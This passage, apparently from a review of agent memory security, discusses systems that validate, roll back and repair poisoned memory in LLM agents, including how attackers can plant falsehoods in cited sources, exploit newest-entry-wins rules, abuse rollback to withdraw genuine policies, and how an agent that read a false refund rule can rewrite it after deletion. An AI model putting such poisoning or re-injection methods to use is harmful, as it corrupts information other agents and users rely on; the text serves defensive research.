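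MemTxn also checks entries before storing them, but a snapshot can still contain falsehoods. It accepts a value if the words appear in the same order in the cited source. In one test, this rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones. Like Zhang and Li's source check, however, it would still accept a falsehood that the attacker wrote into the source. Where two entries conflict, the system can select the newer one, which favours whoever writes last, as on an append-only board. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier entry gives the film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship as France and a later one gives it as Malaysia, so the system selects Malaysia.

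Cui and colleagues state that the system doesn't guarantee that a source is true and that it needs an intact snapshot. They consider a recovery successful when the memory matches the saved state and passes consistency checks, so restoring the poisoned snapshot from 22 March would count as a complete success.

### Several agents and one repair

Measures of recovery therefore need to include what agents do with the repaired memory. Few studies measure this. The 435 works surveyed by Ding and colleagues focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. The survey calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of stored information and proposes a test protocol that scores memory changes and recovery as well as answer quality. It also names properties that a store should preserve, such as extending deletions to derived entries and tracing what a rollback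 must cover. An agent that resets after each task meets these requirements automatically because it keeps no memory that could need repair.

Ding and colleagues list rollback in shared memory among the open problems, especially who has the authority to undo what. One agent's owner may want to remove an entry that another team still needs. The survey also treats rollback as a new target for attackers, since someone who gets a genuine policy marked as faulty could make the system withdraw it and everything built on it.

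A deleted entry can also return if an agent read it before the deletion. Suppose a support agent reads the false refund rule at 9:55 and an engineer deletes it at 10:00. The agent still has the rule in its context, and when it finishes its task at 10:02, it saves "no approval needed" as a new entry with a new identifier. To prevent this, the engineer has to stop agents from writing, discard the affected contexts and clean the store before restarting the team.

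When Zhao and colleagues tested two overlapping repairs, MemoRepair took 1.86 times as long but left no affected entry available. It also succeeded when a copy of the store lost its connection and later rejoined, which took 1.12 times as long. These tests covered only the stored entries and their copies. An agent still working from the old text could write it back after either repair.
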